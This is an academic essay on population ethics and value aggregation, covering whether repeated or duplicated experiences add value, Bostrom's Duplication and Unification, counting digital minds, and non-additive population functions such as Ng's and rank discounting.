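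Velleman discusses and rejects the explanation that later goods count for more. If we multiply the welfare of the four stages by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the improving life is worth 60 and the declining one 40. This rule is still additive, because each stage's contribution depends only on its own welfare and date. But Velleman doubts that dates matter in themselves. He imagines a politician who must choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. The politician would care much more if he learned that the later success would complete a long climb and the earlier one would begin a decline.

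Velleman thinks later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He compares two lives that each contain ten years of unhappy marriage followed by contentment. In one, the couple's troubles lead to a happier relationship. In the other, the person divorces and finds happiness with someone else. Even if both lives are equally good from day to day, the unhappy years contribute to the later happiness in the first life but are wasted in the second.

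On this view, how much a moment contributes to a life depends on other moments, so we can't add up the values of moments to get the value of the life. But Velleman's argument concerns only the parts of a single life, so we could still add the values of whole lives across people. The argument also doesn't support the claim that repeated goods are generally worth less. A second election victory that came after years of defeat might add more to a life than the first.

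In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) considers a 25-year-old who can either die at 75 or take an even chance of living to 125 or dying immediately. Both options give an average of 50 more years, but Chappell thinks the certain option is better, and not merely because it avoids risk. The later years may add less value because, for example, a second child may matter less to someone who already has one. Extra years can also be worth more than earlier ones. Someone with a year to live might reasonably value twenty extra years more than twenty times as much as one extra year, because they would then have time to raise a family.

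Chappell also defends people who seem to prefer more pain to less. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, subjects held their hands in very cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another did the same and then kept their hands in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman and colleagues considered this a mistake, since the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Chappell suggests that the milder ending may really have made the experience better as a whole. But subjects may have remembered the recent, milder pain more clearly, so the result is weak evidence against adding up the value of separate moments.

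### Can we restore additivity by redescribing the goods?

A defender of adding can reply that Velleman has described the moments too narrowly. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, propose that a person's well-being at a moment includes the value of what they have at that moment considered alone, the value of the moment in light of their past, and the value of their expectations of the future. On this view, a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments.

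If earlier events change the value of a later one, we can count that change as part of well-being at the later time. In a deliberately silly example from the literature, tapping one cat on the nose on Monday and two on Tuesday makes it more valuable to tap three on Wednesday. We can count the extra value as part of Wednesday's well-being. In the same way, we can count a second hearing of a song as worth less because it is a repeat.

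This reply works for any view about what makes a life good, which is a problem for it. Let V be any rule for valuing lives, with an empty life at 0. If a life consists of events e₁ to eₙ, we can say that event k contributes

V(e₁, …, eₖ) − V(e₁, …, eₖ₋₁).

These differences always add up to the value of the whole life. If one hearing is worth 10 and two are worth 16, the contributions are 10 and 6. If two were worth 3, the contributions would be 10 and −7. Additivity is therefore compatible with every ranking of lives if each event's contribution may depend on everything before it.

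Brown shows how far redescription can go with an example based on Kant's view that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous but worse if they are vicious.

| Person | Value |
|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 |

We can't get these values by adding one number for virtue to another for happiness, because happiness adds 2 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if they are vicious. But we can get them by adding the values of different facts. Suppose it is worth 4 that a person is not both vicious and happy, 2 that they are not both vicious and unhappy, 0 that they are not both virtuous and unhappy, and −2 that they are not both virtuous and happy. Three of these facts are true of each person, and their values add up to the number in the table. For the virtuous and happy person, the sum is 4 + 2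 + 0 = 6.

Brown concludes that additivity is significant only when at least some of the parts could exist on their own. A quarter of a painting could hang on a wall by itself, so we can ask what it is worth alone. But the fact that someone is not both vicious and happy can only be true as part of some more specific situation, and Brown thinks nothing practical depends on its value.

By this test, the question about repetition has a real answer. A person could hear a song just once, so we can ask whether two hearings are worth twice as much as one. But nobody could have a second hearing without a first, so adding up hearings described as "first" and "second" only restates what we already believed about the value of the whole life.

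Hersch and Weltman's proposal still affects how well off people are on particular days. Velleman stipulates that a day in the second marriage is as good as a day in the first would have been. To explain why one life is better, Hersch and Weltman would have to say that some of its days are better, even if they feel the same. Hedonists who count only how a moment feels can't accept this. Nelson (2020) describes a strict hedonism on which welfare is the amount of pleasure minus pain, so two hearings that each give 10 units of pleasure must together be worth 20.

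### Does the answer depend on the person?

Velleman and his opponents assume that one method of combining goods is correct for everyone. Frugé argues in *Aggregating Personal Value* that the goods in a person's life instead combine in whatever way that person values.

Frugé distinguishes valuing particular goods from valuing a way of combining them. Suppose someone changes their mind about the importance of improving over time. If this changes how good particular events in their life are for them, their attitude was about those events. If it changes only how good their life is as a whole, their attitude was about how the goods combine.

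Suppose Ann and Ben each hear a song twice, and each hearing on its own gives them 10 units of value. If Ann cares only about the total, her two hearings are worth 20 together. If Ben cares about variety in his life as a whole, his two might be worth 16. On Frugé's view, both can be right about their own lives.

Frugé's main argument starts from the idea that things are good for us because we value them. Suppose hot coffee gives someone 7 units of good from its taste and 5 units of bad from a burnt tongue. Valuing the taste and disvaluing the burn don't settle how the two combine, so Frugé thinks a further attitude must settle it. In *Combining Good and Bad*, he adds that the net value must be a different kind of value from the good and bad that produce it, because they offset each other and yet both remain. The taste is just as good even if the burn outweighs it.

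This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that pleasure is good for people whatever they value. It also has the odd consequence that persuading Ben to care only about totals would make his life 4 units better, even though no experience in it would have changed or become better for him.

### What experiments on repetition measure

In a study by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, people heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and their enjoyment had clearly fallen after the sixth. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein later suspected, in *Is variety the spice of life?* (2011), that the lack of breaks contributed more to this decline than the repetition itself.

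In one experiment, 106 members of an online panel chose their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Each person then listened to nine plays, either of their favourite every time or of a random mix of all three. Some heard the songs back to back, and others had a one-minute break between them. People who had no breaks enjoyed the mix more than the repeated favourite, but those who had breaks enjoyed the repeated favourite more, and their enjoyment of it did not fall significantly over the nine plays.

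In their next experiment, 70 students chose ten pieces of classical music from a set of nine. With two-minute breaks between pieces, students who chose all ten in advance picked more variety than those who chose one piece at a time, and enjoyed the music less. Without breaks, the two groups chose similar amounts of variety. A third experiment, with usable data from 138 of 150 students, used beach photographs and breaks of up to 90 seconds. People again chose more variety in advance, averaging 9.6 different photographs against 9.1, but there was only weak evidence that this difference depended on the length of the break.

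In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating it, while others actually repeated it. The predictions were too low, even when enjoyment did fall. Two further studies suggested that people had overlooked how much was left to discover, since the error depended on how complex the material was. In the last two, people accepted a drawback to avoid a repeat that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative.

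None of these experiments can show whether equally enjoyable repeats are equally valuable, because people who count repeats at full value and people who discount them can expect the same enjoyment ratings. Part of what O'Brien's participants enjoyed the second time was also new, so they were not having the same experience twice.

The results do give us a reason to distrust some intuitions about repetition. If people expect repeats to be duller than they are, they may find it hard to imagine a repeated pleasure without boredom, even when a philosopher tells them there is none.

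### What remains without boredom?

The best-known philosophical argument against endless repetition is that it leads to boredom. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has lived to 342 by taking an elixir that keeps her body and character fixed at 42. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams argued that anyone with a fixed character would eventually run out of things that could engage them. If their character changed enough to prevent this, it would be unclear why they should now want that future for themselves.

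John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are *self-exhausting* and others are *repeatable*. Someone who climbs a mountain just to prove that they can may not want to do it again. But people return to good food, sex and music throughout their lives, and Fischer thought that such pleasures could remain rewarding forever if suitably spaced out. Galak and colleagues' results fit his emphasis on spacing, but results from nine songs don't show that a pleasure could last forever.

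Williams and Fischer disagree about whether repeated experiences would stay rewarding. Even if Fischer is right, we can still ask whether each pleasure adds as much to a life as the one before. Bramble thinks that a pure repeat adds nothing, but he recognises that this is hard to accept about a cup of coffee that someone enjoys every morning. He replies that many apparent repeats contain something new, and that even pure repeats can relax us or keep us going until the next new pleasure. But if someone enjoys a cup exactly like yesterday's and then dies suddenly, the cup has neither of these benefits, and Bramble must say that their life would have been just as good without it.

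Chappell suggests a different reason why some repeats might not count. During a long operation, a groggy patient's pain may become so uniform that it makes no difference to them whether it lasts two hours or four. If nothing distinguishes the later moments from the earlier ones, Chappell thinks we may have reason to count the pain the same in either case. He doubts that four hours of such pain contain more experienced pain than two, so he would not be discounting a repeated experience. His proposal therefore doesn't support the view that a second experience is fully felt but matters less.

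If repeated pleasures add less and less value even when fully felt, we also have to decide whether repeated pains matter less. Suppose a patient feels every minute of an unchanging agony, and a doctor can end it after two hours instead of four. If repeated pain counts for nothing, ending it early does the patient no intrinsic good. One could discount only repeated pleasures, but would then need to explain why repetition matters for pleasure and not for pain. The same difficulty arises if identical experiences occur in different minds.

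## Do identical copies of an experience each count?

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of a brain that is enjoying a song, and both brains go through the same states until the song ends. How much value the copy adds depends on whether the two brains have one experience each or share a single one. If there are two experiences, it also depends on whether the second is worth as much as the first.

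In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that there are two experiences *Duplication* and the view that there is only one *Unification*. Suppose the experience is worth 10 when only one brain has it.

| View | Number of experiences | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Unification | 1 | 10 |
| Duplication, and copies count in full | 2 | 20 |
| Duplication, and copies count for less | 2 | 16 |

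Only the last view conflicts with adding up the value of experiences. Someone who accepts Unification can still count every experience in full, but thinks there are fewer of them.

Bostrom leaves aside how many people there are, because two people could in principle share one experience. Utilitarians can't leave this aside. If Ann and Bob share a pleasure worth 10, a theory that adds up experiences counts it once, but a theory that adds up people's welfare may count it twice, because Ann and Bob are each better off by 10.

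### Copying a brain in pain

Bostrom's main argument for Duplication uses the case of a brain in severe pain. If Duplication is true, copying the brain creates a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to do it. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no moral reason to object. On this view, even torturing someone would add no pain if a brain elsewhere were already in the exact state the torture produced. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, especially since an infinite universe would probably already contain every possible human brain state, and concludes that we should accept Duplication.

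This argument starts from a moral judgement and ends with a claim about how many experiences exist. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Bostrom describes the paper as arguing "on ethical and epistemological grounds". We normally reason the other way. To find out whether hooking a fish hurts it, we study the fish rather than infer its pain from our belief that hooking it is wrong. Our judgement about the copied brain may depend on already assuming that the copy would have a pain of its own.

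Bostrom suggests in reply that the number of experiences is more than a choice of words, even when everyone agrees that two lumps of matter are going through the same processes. On his view, the claim that there are two experiences gets part of its meaning from what it implies for ethics and for our use of evidence, so moral judgements would be relevant to whether it is true. But if "there are two pains" partly means that making the copy is worse, the number of pains can't fully explain why it is worse. A utilitarian who wants to count experiences first and then add up their value needs some other way to count them.

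We could also accept Bostrom's moral judgement but reject Duplication. Even if two people share a single pain, making the copy may still be wrong because a second person now suffers.

Two of Bostrom's other arguments don't depend on ethics. In one, he supposes that the universe is so large that observers somewhere make every possible observation, including mistaken ones. We measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K. Bostrom argues that this is evidence that the temperature really is 2.7 K because, if it is, far more observers see 2.7 K than 3.1 K. If Unification were true, each exact experience would exist only once, however many brains had it, so experiences of seeing 2.7 K would be no more common than experiences of seeing 3.1 K. This is a serious problem for Unification, but only if the universe is that large and we should reason from how common our observations are.

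His other argument is that Unification would make your experience depend on distant brains. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. But a defender of Unification can deny that it stops. Two printed copies of a poem contain one poem, and each copy contains all of it. In the same way, two brains could each produce the same single experience.

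Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small parts between them until all the matter has changed places. He seems to argue that if you began as one of the brains, no single swap moved you, yet you ended up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say is yours.

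### Can there be 1.78 experiences?

If copying a brain creates a second experience, there must be some point at which the second experience appears. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. He then imagines slicing every wire and component of such a computer lengthwise, putting a sheet of insulation between the halves, and moving the halves apart.

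He argues that the second experience appears when we add the insulation. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half responds only to its own inputs, and we have two computers running the same program.

We could add the insulation one component at a time. A single component is too simple to have an experience, so doubling it and merging the outputs creates no new experience. But as the separate stretches get longer, one may become large enough to produce part of the experience by itself. The computer might then have two experiences of a song's chorus and one of its verses, which is strange, but the number of experiences of each part is still a whole number.

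We could instead add very thin insulation everywhere and gradually thicken it, so that signals cross between the halves less and less often. If it remains random which signals cross, the two halves become partly independent, and equally so for every part of the experience.

Bostrom finds the same problem in a single computer with unreliable parts. If each component gives the right output 99 per cent of the time, the chance of 1,000 operations without an error is about 1 in 23,000. In such a lucky run, the computer would go through the same states as a reliable one. If its outputs were completely random and it still went through those states, Bostrom thinks it would only have mimicked the program by luck and would have had no experience. He also thinks it implausible that a tiny improvement in reliability could switch on a complete experience. He concludes that there can be more or less of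 an experience even though it feels exactly the same. One computer might have 0.85 of an experience, and two partly separated ones might have 1.78. Reducing the quantity of a pain from 1 unit to 0.3 would mean less pain in the same sense as when one person feels it instead of two.

The lack of a sharp boundary is not enough to show that there can be a fractional number of experiences. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but we don't count a man who has lost half his hair as half of a bald man. It may instead be indeterminate whether the unreliable computer has the experience. Bostrom replies that fractional numbers could serve as a more precise version of our concept of a mind. We would then have to choose which version to use. He offers 0.85 and 1.78 only as examples and doesn't say how reliable the components must be to produce them.

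A sum can cope with fractions if we multiply the welfare of each kind of experience by how much of it there is:

V = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₖwₖ.

Here w is the welfare of one full experience of some kind and q is its quantity. A pain of −10 contributes −17.8 if its quantity is 1.78, and −3 if its quantity is 0.3. We still add up the contributions, but we can no longer find the quantities by counting. Oddly, the formula also implies that an engineer could make a pain matter less by fitting less reliable chips, as long as they happened to give the right outputs, even though the sufferer would feel no difference.

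Anyone who discounts copies must also decide how to value a fraction of a copy. Suppose the first experience counts in full and each copy counts for 60 per cent. If one experience is worth 10, then 1.78 experiences might be worth 10 + 0.78 × 6 = 14.68, but this calculation doesn't follow from a rule that covers only whole copies.

### Losing 99 copies out of 100

Wei Dai's forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* supposes that we live in a computer simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running without affecting one another. The organisation running them is almost out of money, and we can choose what it does next.

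- *Option A.* It shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the end of the universe.
- *Option B.* It takes a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

On average, one copy survives under either option, so anyone who counts every copy in full and maximises expected value will be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers A, arguing that extra copies add little as long as one survives.

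| How we value copies | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts in full | 1 | 1 |
| Value is the square root of the number of copies | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unification | 1 | 0.01 |

A preference for A therefore doesn't show whether there is only one experience or extra experiences count for less, as Wei Dai recognised in the comments. It may not even show much confidence in either view. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that every copy counts in full, and gives Unification the remaining 1 per cent, should still choose A, because it is never worse and might be much better. If the gamble had a 2 per cent chance of success, the same reasoning would favour A only for someone who thought Unification more likely than not.

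One commenter preferred A out of risk aversion. Another replied that risk aversion makes sense for money because money has diminishing returns, but we would still have to explain why copies of an experience have diminishing returns too.

We can avoid this complication by removing the gamble. *Replication Ethics* (2017) supposes that we can either emulate the same life of a dying woman, Alice, N times or emulate the lives of N different people once each. All the lives are equally valuable, and nobody outside observes them. If we add up the welfare of each emulation, the two options are equally good. Preferring N different people suggests that copies matter less, but again this could be because there are fewer experiences or because each is worth less.

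Another commenter on Wei Dai's post asked what would change if someone else were certain to keep 50 more copies running. If Unification is true, it would then not matter whether we chose A or B, or whether the organisation shut down all 100 copies and spent the money on fun. The commenter still thought that shutting them all down would be worse, and concluded that A and B are equally good after all. Wei Dai suggested that the intuition in favour of A applies only to copies that are fairly close together. But distance makes no difference under Unification, or under a discount that depends only on the number of copies.

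### Value that grows more slowly than the number of copies

*(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* considers a rule under which the total value of N lives depends on how similar they are. If the lives are identical, the total is the same however large N is. If they are completely different, it grows in proportion to N, and if they are very similar, it grows more slowly. One motivating case is a transporter that copies a traveller and destroys the original. Destroying the original almost immediately seems fine, but doing so after a full day, when the two have had different experiences, seems much worse.

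The author eventually abandons this rule because it seems to conflict with ordinary reasoning about probability. Suppose you gain a dollar in 99 out of 100 parallel worlds and lose a dollar in the other. Your average gain is 98 cents. But if the 99 winners are identical and count as one, the gain and the loss cancel out.

This conflict arises only if all 100 worlds exist. If only one exists, a 99 per cent probability of winning doesn't mean there are 99 winners, so discounting copies leaves the probability unchanged. The author also appeals to the law of large numbers, under which the share of wins in many independent trials tends towards the probability of winning. This doesn't imply that 99 winners matter 99 times as much as one.

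A commenter on Wei Dai's post proposed instead that copies should share the moral weight of the original. Otherwise anyone who could easily copy themselves could multiply their votes and their moral importance. This is a good reason not to give every copy a vote, but less clearly a reason to discount a copy's pain. If 100 copies shared one unit of moral weight, torturing one of them would matter only a hundredth as much as torturing someone with no copies.

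### One shade of difference

Unification has an awkward result when two experiences are almost identical. An exact copy adds no value, but if the colour of one background object differs, the copy becomes a second experience, and a theory that counts both in full doubles the total value.

Bostrom had noticed this kind of jump by 1999, when he pointed out on a mailing list that removing a slight difference between two programs would change whether there were definitely two subjects. Hal (1999), in *Re: Subjective counterfactuals*, held that it is meaningless to ask whether an exact replay creates a new consciousness. Hal replied that sameness is not the same as difference, and that only a noticeable difference could distinguish the two. This reply explains why the number of experiences might jump, but not why so much value should depend on a background colour.

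Requiring a noticeable difference also makes counting harder. Suppose three experiences differ only in the shade of a wall. Nobody can tell the first shade from the second or the second from the third, but people can tell the first from the third. If indistinguishable experiences are the same experience, the first is the same as the second and the second is the same as the third, so all three are one experience. But the first and third are noticeably different, so there should be at least two.

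Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, considered the defence of Duplication valid for physicalists but thought Bostrom was unclear about what makes two brains or two experiences identical. Someone who accepts Duplication and counts copies in full can largely avoid this problem, because only the number of separate experiences matters. If copies count for less, we need to know what makes something a copy.

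Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job" (2015) uses Unification to explain why God allows evil. Job asks why God didn't make a perfectly happy universe. God says that he did, but that making it twice would have added nobody, because identical people are one person. So he made every perfectly happy variation, then universes with a little evil, and eventually ones with a great deal, as long as each contained more happiness than suffering.

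If copies counted in full, Job could ask why God hadn't made another copy of the happiest universe instead of his. If unification is true, this complaint fails because the copy would have added nothing. But the story also assumes that welfare can be added up. Some people in Job's universe have lives that are not worth living, and God accepts this because the universe still increases the total.

In a follow-up to Forethought's draft, MacAskill describes the story as Unification combined with something like the total view. He points out that God gives up nothing by creating Job, but we may have to choose between a new kind of life and a better kind that already exists. Suppose we have the resources for 100 experiences. The best possible experience is worth 10, and each of 100 very different ones is worth 8.

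| What we create | Value if Unification is true | Value if every copy counts in full |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exact copies of the best experience | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 versions of it with different background shades | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 very different experiences | 800 | 800 |

Under Unification, exact copies of an experience don't count separately, but 100 trivial variations are still better than 100 very different experiences. MacAskill tried basing his own view on Unification, but found that it didn't capture the intuition that had motivated him, which was against a uniform future. In his view, the more similar lives are, the less value they add, so a slight change of colour makes almost no difference.

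### What must we settle before adding?

An additive theory needs a way to identify separate items, even if every item counts in full. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for the mind in a language model. It could be the model itself, the hardware running it, or what David Chalmers calls a *thread*, a series of running copies that continue the same conversation in turn. Suppose one model handles 1,000 conversations on ten computers, and each mind has a welfare of 5. The total is 5 if we count models, 50 if we count computers, and 5,000 if we count threads. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates.

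Looking for separate agents may not help. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent sets of beliefs and desires. It also describes a system that starts seventeen copies of itself to work on one task, and in such a group those sets are very hard to separate.

We also need to decide how to measure an experience's length. If we run a program at double speed, its experiences take half as long by the clock but may feel just as long. Mogensen argues that feeling longer does not in itself make an experience contribute more to welfare, but he doesn't argue that we should use clock time instead.

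One alternative is to measure computation instead of counting minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that this avoids questions about identity, but that we still need to interpret the resulting numbers. For example, if we double every component of Bostrom's computer and merge each pair's outputs, the machine performs twice as many basic operations, but on his account it still has only one experience.

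## How have non-additive functions been built for populations?

Even if we know how many lives an outcome contains and how good each one is, we still have to decide how to weigh quantity against quality. Philosophers and economists have designed most non-additive functions for populations so that a huge number of poor lives would not outweigh a small number of excellent ones.

To compare these functions, we can apply them all to the same two populations. The first has 10 lives at welfare 100, and the second has 2,000 lives at welfare 1, a level at which life is barely worth living.

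### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view ranks the larger population higher, by 2,000 to 1,000. More generally, suppose n people have a high welfare level h, and a life barely worth living has welfare ε. A population at ε has the larger total once it contains more than nh/ε people. This number is finite for any h and ε, so the total view implies that some population of lives barely worth living is always better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, just over a trillion people at welfare 1 have a larger total than ten billion at 100.

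The argument assumes that every extra life at ε adds the same positive amount. On critical-level views the amount is not positive, while on non-additive views it depends on who else exists. Other philosophers do not dispute the argument but suggest that its conclusion may be acceptable. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) count J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Michael Huemer among them in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*.

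### Averaging

The average view, which divides total welfare by the number of lives, ranks the 10 lives higher because their average is 100 rather than 1. No number of lives at 1 can raise the average above 1, so this view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

The average view gives no weight to population size. In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) discusses Parfit's example of Adam and Eve, who live alone at 100 each and can create 100 people at 99 without affecting themselves. Doing so would lower the average to about 99.02, so the view implies that creating these people makes things worse. It also ranks one life at 101 above ten billion lives at 100. Adding a bad life can even count as an improvement. If ten people are at −100, adding an eleventh at −50 raises the average to about −95.

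There are also several ways to average. The total is the same whether we first add up the welfare in each life or the welfare at each time, but Hurka's *Average utilitarianisms* (1982) points out that the order matters for averages. Suppose that in one outcome, one person lives for 80 years at 1 unit of welfare a year. In another, two people live for 40 years each, one after the other, at 1.5 units a year. The first outcome has the higher average welfare per life (80 units against 60), but the second has the higher average per year (1.5 units against 1).

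### Critical levels

Critical-level views, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and are still additive. In the simplest version, each life contributes its welfare minus the critical level c. If c is 5, the 10 lives at welfare 100 are worth 10 × (100 − 5) = 950, and the 2,000 lives at welfare 1 are worth 2,000 × (1 − 5) = −8,000. Each life at 1 lowers the total, so no number of them can outweigh the 10 lives at 100.

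Enough lives just above the critical level can still outweigh excellent ones. If the critical level is 5, a life at 5.1 contributes 0.1, so 9,501 such lives are better than 10 lives at 100. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, call this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. Raising the critical level makes this conclusion easier to accept, because the lives in the larger population are then better. But it also makes more lives count against a population even though they are good for the people living them.

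Broome objected in 1992 that it is hard to identify and justify a single critical level. Blackorby and Donaldson replied by proposing a range of levels. Under their proposal, one population is at least as good as another of a different size only if this holds at every level in the range (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025, *The structure of critical sets*). If the range runs from 0 to 10, we can't rank our two populations, because the 2,000 lives are better at level 0, by 2,000 to 1,000, and the 10 lives are better at level 10, by 900 to −18,000. If the range runs from 2 to 10, the 10 lives are better.

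### Extra lives that add less and less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the thought that extra people add more value when few people exist. We work hard to save the last few members of an endangered species because so few are left, and he suggested that something similar may be true of people. On his *variable-value* view, the value of a population is

V = average welfare × f(n),

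where f(n) grows with the number of people but never exceeds some limit. When few people exist, f(n) is close to n, so V is close to total welfare. When many exist, f(n) barely changes, so V depends almost entirely on the average.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave this idea a complete formula. In a standard version,

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹,

where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, then f(10) is about 6.51 and f(2,000) is about 10. The 10 lives at 100 are worth about 651 and the 2,000 lives at 1 are worth about 10. Adding more lives at 1 to the larger population can never take its value above 10.

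Diminishing value isn't enough without this limit. If f(n) were √n, the 10 lives would be worth about 316, and just over 100,000 lives at 1 would be worth more.

Ng's function also gives a more plausible result in the Adam and Eve case. Creating the 100 people raises the value from 190 to about 990, because the increase in population far outweighs the slight fall in the average.

In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, Ng (1989) named his proposal Theory X′, after Theory X, Parfit's name for the unknown theory that would solve these problems. But Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and thought impartial comparisons should be based on total welfare. He added that we may still choose to be partial where our own interests are at stake.

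On variable-value views, adding a life worth living can make things worse. If we add an eleventh person to the 10 people at welfare 100, Ng's function falls if the newcomer's welfare is below about 44. Hurka accepted that his view has this kind of consequence. Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, replied that such compromises are no improvement on the average view, because they face the same objections in large populations. One objection is that the welfare of people long dead can determine whether creating someone is good.

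Another objection is that these views might imply that we should kill people whose welfare is below average. Hurka answers, in a passage quoted in *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), that a complete moral theory needs constraints on how we pursue better populations, including one against killing. The objection is also weaker if the average includes everyone who ever lives. In that case, killing someone whose remaining years would be good lowers their lifetime welfare but doesn't remove them from the average.

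### Counting the best-off first

Sider wanted to show that the value of extra people could diminish without a good life ever making things worse. His function, *geometrism*, puts people in two lists. One contains everyone with zero or positive welfare, from best-off to worst-off. The other contains everyone with negative welfare, starting with the worst-off. In each list, each place has k times the weight of the place before it:

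V = (g₁ + kg₂ + k²g₃ + …) + (b₁ + kb₂ + k²b₃ + …),

where the g's are the welfare levels in the good list and the b's are those in the bad list.

When everyone has the same positive welfare, geometrism gives the same result as Ng's function, so with k at 0.9 our two populations are worth about 651 and 10. The two functions differ when we add someone worse off. If we add a life at 1 to the 10 lives at 100, the value under Ng's function falls from 651 to about 624. Under geometrism, the newcomer takes eleventh place and adds about 0.35, while everyone else keeps their weight. A better-off newcomer would push some people down the list, but each place would then go to someone at least as well off as its previous holder.

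Sider didn't endorse geometrism, partly because of what it implies about inequality. With k at 0.9, two people at 50 are worth 50 + 45 = 95, but one at 96 and one at 0 are worth 96. It would therefore be better to take all 50 from one person even if the other gained only 46. A k closer to 1 makes the acceptable loss smaller, but the function still gives more weight to the better-off.

Geometrism also limits how bad suffering can be. With k at 0.9, lives at −10 contribute −10, −9, −8.1 and so on, so their sum never falls below −100. One life at 101 would outweigh any number of them. Ng's function has the same limit for a population in which everyone is at −10. Asheim and Zuber mention a variant, attributed to Hurka, that avoids this by using total welfare whenever the average is negative.

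### Counting the worst-off first

Asheim and Zuber's *rank-discounted* view puts everyone in a single list that begins with the worst-off person. Leaving out an optional adjustment that gives extra priority to people with low welfare, the formula is

V = β(w₁ − c) + β²(w₂ − c) + … + βⁿ(wₙ − c),

where w₁ is the lowest welfare level and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9 and c is 0, the 10 lives are worth about 586 and the 2,000 lives about 9.

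Rank discounting is motivated by fairness between generations. Suppose the present generation can make a sacrifice that slightly benefits every later one. Adding up welfare always favors the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, while leximin never allows it if everyone would otherwise be equally well off. Rank discounting allows a trade-off between these extremes. Discounting by date would too, but it would give future people less weight just because they live later. Rank discounting would give them more weight if climate change left them worse off than us. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) describes the extremes to avoid as a dictatorship of the single worst-off person and a dictatorship of many better-off people.

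Rank discounting keeps a limited form of separability. Adding the same person to two populations of equal size never changes how the two rank against each other if that person is worse off, or better off, than everyone else in both. Pivato, in *Rank-additive Population Axiology*, has since described a family of functions that generalises both this view and Sider's.

As with Ng's function, adding a good life can make things worse. If we add a life at 1 to the 10 lives at 100, the new life comes first in the list and the others all get less weight, so the value falls from 586 to about 528. Adding any life below about 65 would lower the value. Asheim and Zuber reply that adding people with low welfare may increase inequality, which is a common reason to doubt that adding good lives is never bad.

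Tarsney and Thomas describe a result that inequality doesn't seem to explain. Suppose 100 people are at welfare level 100 and β is 0.9. Adding one person at 99 lowers the value by about 0.9. Adding any number of people at 1,000 afterwards raises it by at most about 0.2, because their place at the end of the list gives them almost no weight. They call this result the Snobbish Conclusion and think it is crazy.

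### Sharing a fixed stock of resources

These views also disagree about how many people should share limited resources, a problem that Asheim and Zuber study with a simple model. Suppose we have 400 units of some good, and a person with s units has welfare 10√s − 10, so a person needs more than one unit to have a life worth living. All the views in this table favour equal shares.

| View | Best number of people | Welfare of each |
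|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 190 |
| Ng's function or rank discounting, factor 0.9 | 9 | about 57 |
| Critical level 5 | 44 | about 20 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

People with tiny shares gain a lot from slightly larger ones, so beyond some point adding more people lowers the total. The total view therefore doesn't imply that we should create as many lives barely worth living as possible here. The Repugnant Conclusion is about which population would be better if we could have either, and we might never face that choice.

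### The Sadistic Conclusion

Suppose we start with the 10 lives at 100 and must add either one person at −10 or 100 people at 1. Ng's function gives about 618 if we add the one bad life and about 100 if we add the 100 good ones. The bad life lowers the average by only 10, while the good lives lower it by 90. On Ng's function, it is therefore better to add one bad life than 100 good ones. Gustaf Arrhenius raised this problem in 2000 and gave the name *Sadistic Conclusion* to the claim that adding only people with negative welfare can be better than adding only people with positive welfare.

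| View | 10 lives at 100 | After adding one life at −10 | After adding 100 lives at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 990 | 1,100 |
| Average | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Critical level 5 | 950 | 935 | 550 |
| Ng's function, factor 0.9 | 651 | 618 | 100 |
| Geometrism, factor 0.9 | 651 | 641 | 655 |
| Rank discounting, factor 0.9 | 586 | 519 | 9 |

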